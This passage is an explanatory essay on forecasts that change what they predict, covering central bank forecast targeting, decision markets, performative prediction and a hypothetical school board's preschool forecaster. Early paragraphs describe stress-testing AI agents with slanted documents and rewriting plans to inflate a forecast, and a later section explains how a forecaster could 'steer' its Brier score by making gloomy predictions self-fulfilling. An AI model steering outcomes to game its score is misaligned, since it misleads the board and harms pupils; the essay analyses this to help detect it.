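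Some errors can be found without waiting for results. Usman gave each agent two mirrored sets of five documents, slanted in opposite directions, and measured how far its decisions moved. For models he hadn't used in designing the test, the test correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 sizeable shifts caused by much larger sets of documents. The board could run a similar test on its forecaster in an afternoon, before relying on it for budget decisions.

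The board could also offer prizes to outsiders who sharply raise an existing plan's forecast by rewriting the plan without changing the programme, as a dishonest operator might. Both versions describe the same preschool, so the jump must be an error, and the board can fix it the same week. The board would still need the tax records to find mistakes that affect both versions equally, such as a false belief that early reading drills raise adult earnings.

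## Forecasts that change what they predict

Even if every preschool operator is honest and the forecaster makes no systematic mistakes, the school board's forecasts can still mislead it, because the board acts on them and its actions change what happens to the pupils. Central banks have dealt with this problem the longest.

### Why central banks steer by a forecast

A change in interest rates takes one and a half to two years to affect inflation, so a central bank that waits until inflation is too high acts too late. By the mid-1990s New Zealand, Canada, Britain, Sweden and a few other countries had given their central banks an explicit inflation target, typically 2 percent a year. In *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, Svensson (1996) argued that such a bank should set interest rates so that its own forecast of inflation two years ahead matches the target. If the forecast is above 2 percent,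 the bank raises rates until the forecast falls to 2 percent.

Svensson considers a central bank's inflation forecast an ideal stand-in for future inflation, because it correlates with future inflation more closely than anything else the bank can observe today and is easier for the bank to control than inflation itself. Publishing the forecast also makes the bank easier to hold to account. A bank that misses its inflation target can always blame a shock that came after it set rates, but the public can check whether its forecast was on target at the time. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* lists the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as practising forecast targeting.

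The forecast in Svensson's proposal comes from the bank's own model of the economy, which includes an estimate of how much a rate rise lowers inflation. Other economists wanted the bank to follow outside forecasters or markets. *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (Sumner, 2013) proposes that the US Federal Reserve trade contracts on nominal GDP, the total amount spent on the economy's output. If the target is 3.65 percent growth, the Fed offers to buy or sell any number of contracts at $1.0365, and each pays, in dollars, the ratio of next year's nominal GDP to this year's. Traders who expect 5 percent growth buy, hoping to collect $1.05 per contract. The Fed might withdraw $1,000 from the economy for every dollar of contracts traders buy and add $1,000 for every dollar they sell. Trading stops when the market expects growth to be on target.

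Sumner's best example is the Fed's meeting on September 16, 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Fed kept its interest rate at 2 percent because it was worried about inflation. That day, bond prices implied inflation of only 1.23 percent a year over the next five years, and the actual average was about 1.4 percent. This is one case, picked by an advocate, but the Fed's mistake did a lot of damage.

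### The circularity problem

A central bank could also set policy in response to a market forecast of inflation. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that if traders expect the bank to correct any predicted miss of its inflation target, the forecast stays close to the target and stops showing how much correction the economy needs.

Suppose inflation will be *x* = 6 percent if the bank does nothing, and the target is 2. The bank sees only the forecast *f*, and lowers inflation by *k* points for each point by which the forecast exceeds the target. A forecaster who knows this rule has to allow for the bank's response, so

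$$f = x-k(f-2),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f=\frac{x+2k}{1+k}.$$

| Strength of response (*k*) | Forecast, which comes true | Amount by which the bank lowers inflation | Change in policy from a forecast error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 2.04 | 3.96 | 9.9 |

The economy needs a correction of 4 points in every row. As the bank responds more strongly, its correction gets closer to 4 points, but the signal it relies on shrinks from 2 points to 0.04. With *k* = 99, if the forecaster rounds 2.04 to 2.0, the bank does nothing and inflation is 6 percent. If the forecaster says 2.14 instead, the bank lowers inflation by almost 14 points and prices fall by nearly 8 percent. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, remarks that a very strong response gives the forecaster "extreme power over the economy".

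The bank might try to work backwards from the forecast. If it knows that forecasters assume *k* = 1, it can infer from a forecast of 4 that *x* is 6, so it should use *k* = 2 to lower inflation by 4 points instead of 2. But once forecasters notice, the forecast falls to 3.33, and the bank needs *k* = 3 to get the same correction. Woodford showed in a model of this kind that the bank's best response is always stronger than the one forecasters have assumed, so the two never match. Bernanke and Woodford reached a similar conclusion in a fuller model and advised central banks to rely on their own model of the economy.

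Woodford also describes how a useful indicator can look useless in the data. If the bank can see *x* directly and always offsets it exactly, inflation averages 2 percent whatever *x* was, so *x* doesn't predict inflation at all. The bank would still be wrong to stop watching it. Likewise, if a school board used reading scores to direct extra teaching, and did so perfectly, the scores would no longer predict earnings.

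### One forecast for each possible action

The circularity disappears if the bank asks for a separate forecast for each action it might take. In the example, inflation will be 6 percent if the bank does nothing, 5 if it lowers inflation by one point, and so on down to 2 if it lowers inflation by four. The bank chooses to lower it by four points. Each forecast specifies the action, so traders don't have to guess the bank's response, and an error of 0.1 points in the forecasts changes policy by only 0.1 points.

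Sumner describes a market that forecasts the right policy setting. The Fed would auction its $1.0365 contracts separately for each interest rate it might set. At 2 percent most traders might expect too much growth and want to buy, while at 2.5 percent most might expect too little and want to sell. If buyers and sellers balance at 2.25 percent, the Fed sets that rate and cancels the bids in the other auctions. According to Sumner, Bernanke and Woodford accept that such a market could work. He argues that his main proposal also avoids the problem, because the traders' own buying and selling changes the money supply and the Fed doesn't have to interpret a price.

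Decision markets are conditional for the same reason. If a legislature ran a single market on national welfare and passed a rescue bill whenever the price dropped, the price would often not drop, because traders would expect the rescue. Hanson instead uses separate markets to forecast welfare if a bill passes and if it fails. These markets are subject to decision selection bias, which a central bank would also face if it raised rates mainly when it knew something worrying that traders didn't.

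### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A central bank that sees high inflation in a forecast tries to prevent it, but other responses push the outcome towards the forecast. Woodford gives the example of a bank that adds money to the economy whenever interest rates rise, because it assumes that people want to hold more cash. But interest rates also rise when people expect inflation. If people start to expect inflation for no good reason, rates go up and the bank adds money, which causes the inflation they expected.

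*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its current name in machine learning. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The paper's example is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts strict public health measures and then looks too pessimistic. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), a job centre predicts that someone will be unemployed for a long time and sends them to a training course, after which they find work quickly.

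Goodhart's law involves people who push up a measure for their own benefit. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of forecasts changing their outcomes, which can also happen when everyone is trying to help.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. They distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones. If the outcome changes smoothly with the published forecast, a graph of outcome against forecast, both running from 0 to 100 percent, must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. A forecast at that point comes true after publication.

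This argument can fail when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose each preschool has a 40 percent chance of succeeding without extra help and a 60 percent chance with it, and the board helps any preschool whose forecast is below 50 percent. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 50 percent makes the true chance 60 percent, and any other forecast leaves it at 40 percent.

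Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always avoid this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. Here the forecaster could say 49.9 percent for a random half of the preschools and 50 percent for the rest. Half would get help and 50 percent would succeed overall, so the forecasts would be right on average. But they wouldn't show which preschools will succeed, and the help would go to preschools at random. If the forecaster said 40 percent every time, the forecasts would be 20 points too low and have a worse Brier score (0.28 against 0.25), but every preschool would get help and 60 percent would succeed.

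### A gloomy forecast that comes true

The opposite problem arises if the board funds the most promising preschools instead of helping those that seem likely to fail. Suppose the question is again whether a preschool's pupils will earn at least 3 percent more at age 30 than the children who lost the lottery. The chance is 70 percent with a full budget and 5 percent with half. The board pays the full budget if the forecast is at least 50 percent, and half otherwise.

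| Forecast | Budget | True chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Full | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5% | Half | 5% | 0.05 |

Both forecasts are exactly right. If the board audited 100 such preschools after 25 years, it would find that the gloomy forecaster was accurate and scored much better than the hopeful one. It would not learn that 65 of those preschools would have succeeded with a full budget.

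The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when the forecaster cannot influence the event. Here the forecast determines the budget, and the budget determines the chance of success. A forecaster who cares only about the score should report 5 percent, since failure on half a budget is easy to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *steering* for improving a score by making easily predicted outcomes more likely, without learning anything new.

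Asking for a forecast under each budget fixes only part of this problem. An honest forecaster would say 70 percent with the full budget and 5 percent with half, and the board would see how much difference the full budget makes. But if the board scores only the forecast for the budget it chooses, a forecaster could say 4 percent for the full budget and 5 percent for half. The board would then choose half and never test the 4 percent forecast. To remove this incentive, the board could set some budgets by coin toss and score only those forecasts, with larger payments, so that the forecaster has no influence over which forecast is scored.

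### What happens when a model learns from its own effects

A statistical model's forecasts can gradually become self-fulfilling even when nothing rewards this. Developers usually refit a model when its forecasts become inaccurate, and the new data already include the effects of the old forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a school. Suppose that without forecasts, 70 percent of one group of pupils would graduate and 30 percent of another. Teachers give more attention to pupils with higher forecasts, so each point above 50 percent raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 0.2 points, and each point below lowers it by the same amount. If a model forecasts 70 and 30 percent, 74 and 26 percent graduate. After refitting, it forecasts 74 and 26, and 74.8 and 25.2 percent graduate. With repeated refitting, the forecasts settle at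 75 and 25, where they match the results.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that it fits the data it helped to produce at least as well as any other model would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts the model. But the gap between the two groups has grown from 40 to 50 points.

A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest error after counting its own effect on the results, and it can be more accurate than the stable model. In the school example it would forecast 83 and 17 percent, and 77 and 23 percent would graduate. These forecasts are exaggerated, but their Brier score is slightly better than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the pupils' outcomes more certain. It also widens the gap in graduation rates to 53 points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021)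 shows that refitting can lead to the model with the largest error.

Perdomo points out that developers could instead score a model on how good the results are. In the preschool case, this would reward a forecast of 100 percent for every programme, because every programme would then get its full budget. That may be what the board wants from a budget rule, but the number would no longer be a forecast, and the board couldn't use it to compare programmes.

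### Measuring the effect in practice

Most of this work is theoretical, and researchers have measured the effect in only a few settings. The best-known case is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price later. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who concluded that the formula "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

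Schools have tested early-warning systems that estimate which pupils are likely to fail or drop out, so that teachers can step in to prevent those outcomes. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports experimental evidence that these systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. When such a system works, some of the pupils it flags pass because of the help they receive, which makes its forecasts look less accurate than they were.

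Without an experiment, nobody can tell whether a warning helped prevent the predicted outcome or was wrong. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that estimated each pupil's chance of graduating on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did in response. If a pupil with a low score graduated on time, the records can't show whether a teacher had stepped in or the score had been too low.

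Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a direct test that gives similar groups different forecasts and compares their outcomes. They found that the test works in many settings but fails when researchers can change too few forecasts, and it may be unethical where a worse forecast could do harm. The school board would have both problems. If a high forecast added 4 percentage points to pupils' earnings compared with a low one, the board would need about 320 preschools to detect the effect, and half of them would get a deliberately low forecast. It would need as many preschools to audit its forecasts for a 2-point exaggeration.

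Some effects would show up much sooner. Parents who hear that a preschool has a 5 percent chance of success may send their children elsewhere, and its best teachers may leave. The board could publish its forecasts for only a random half of the preschools, then compare enrolment and staff turnover between the two halves a year later.
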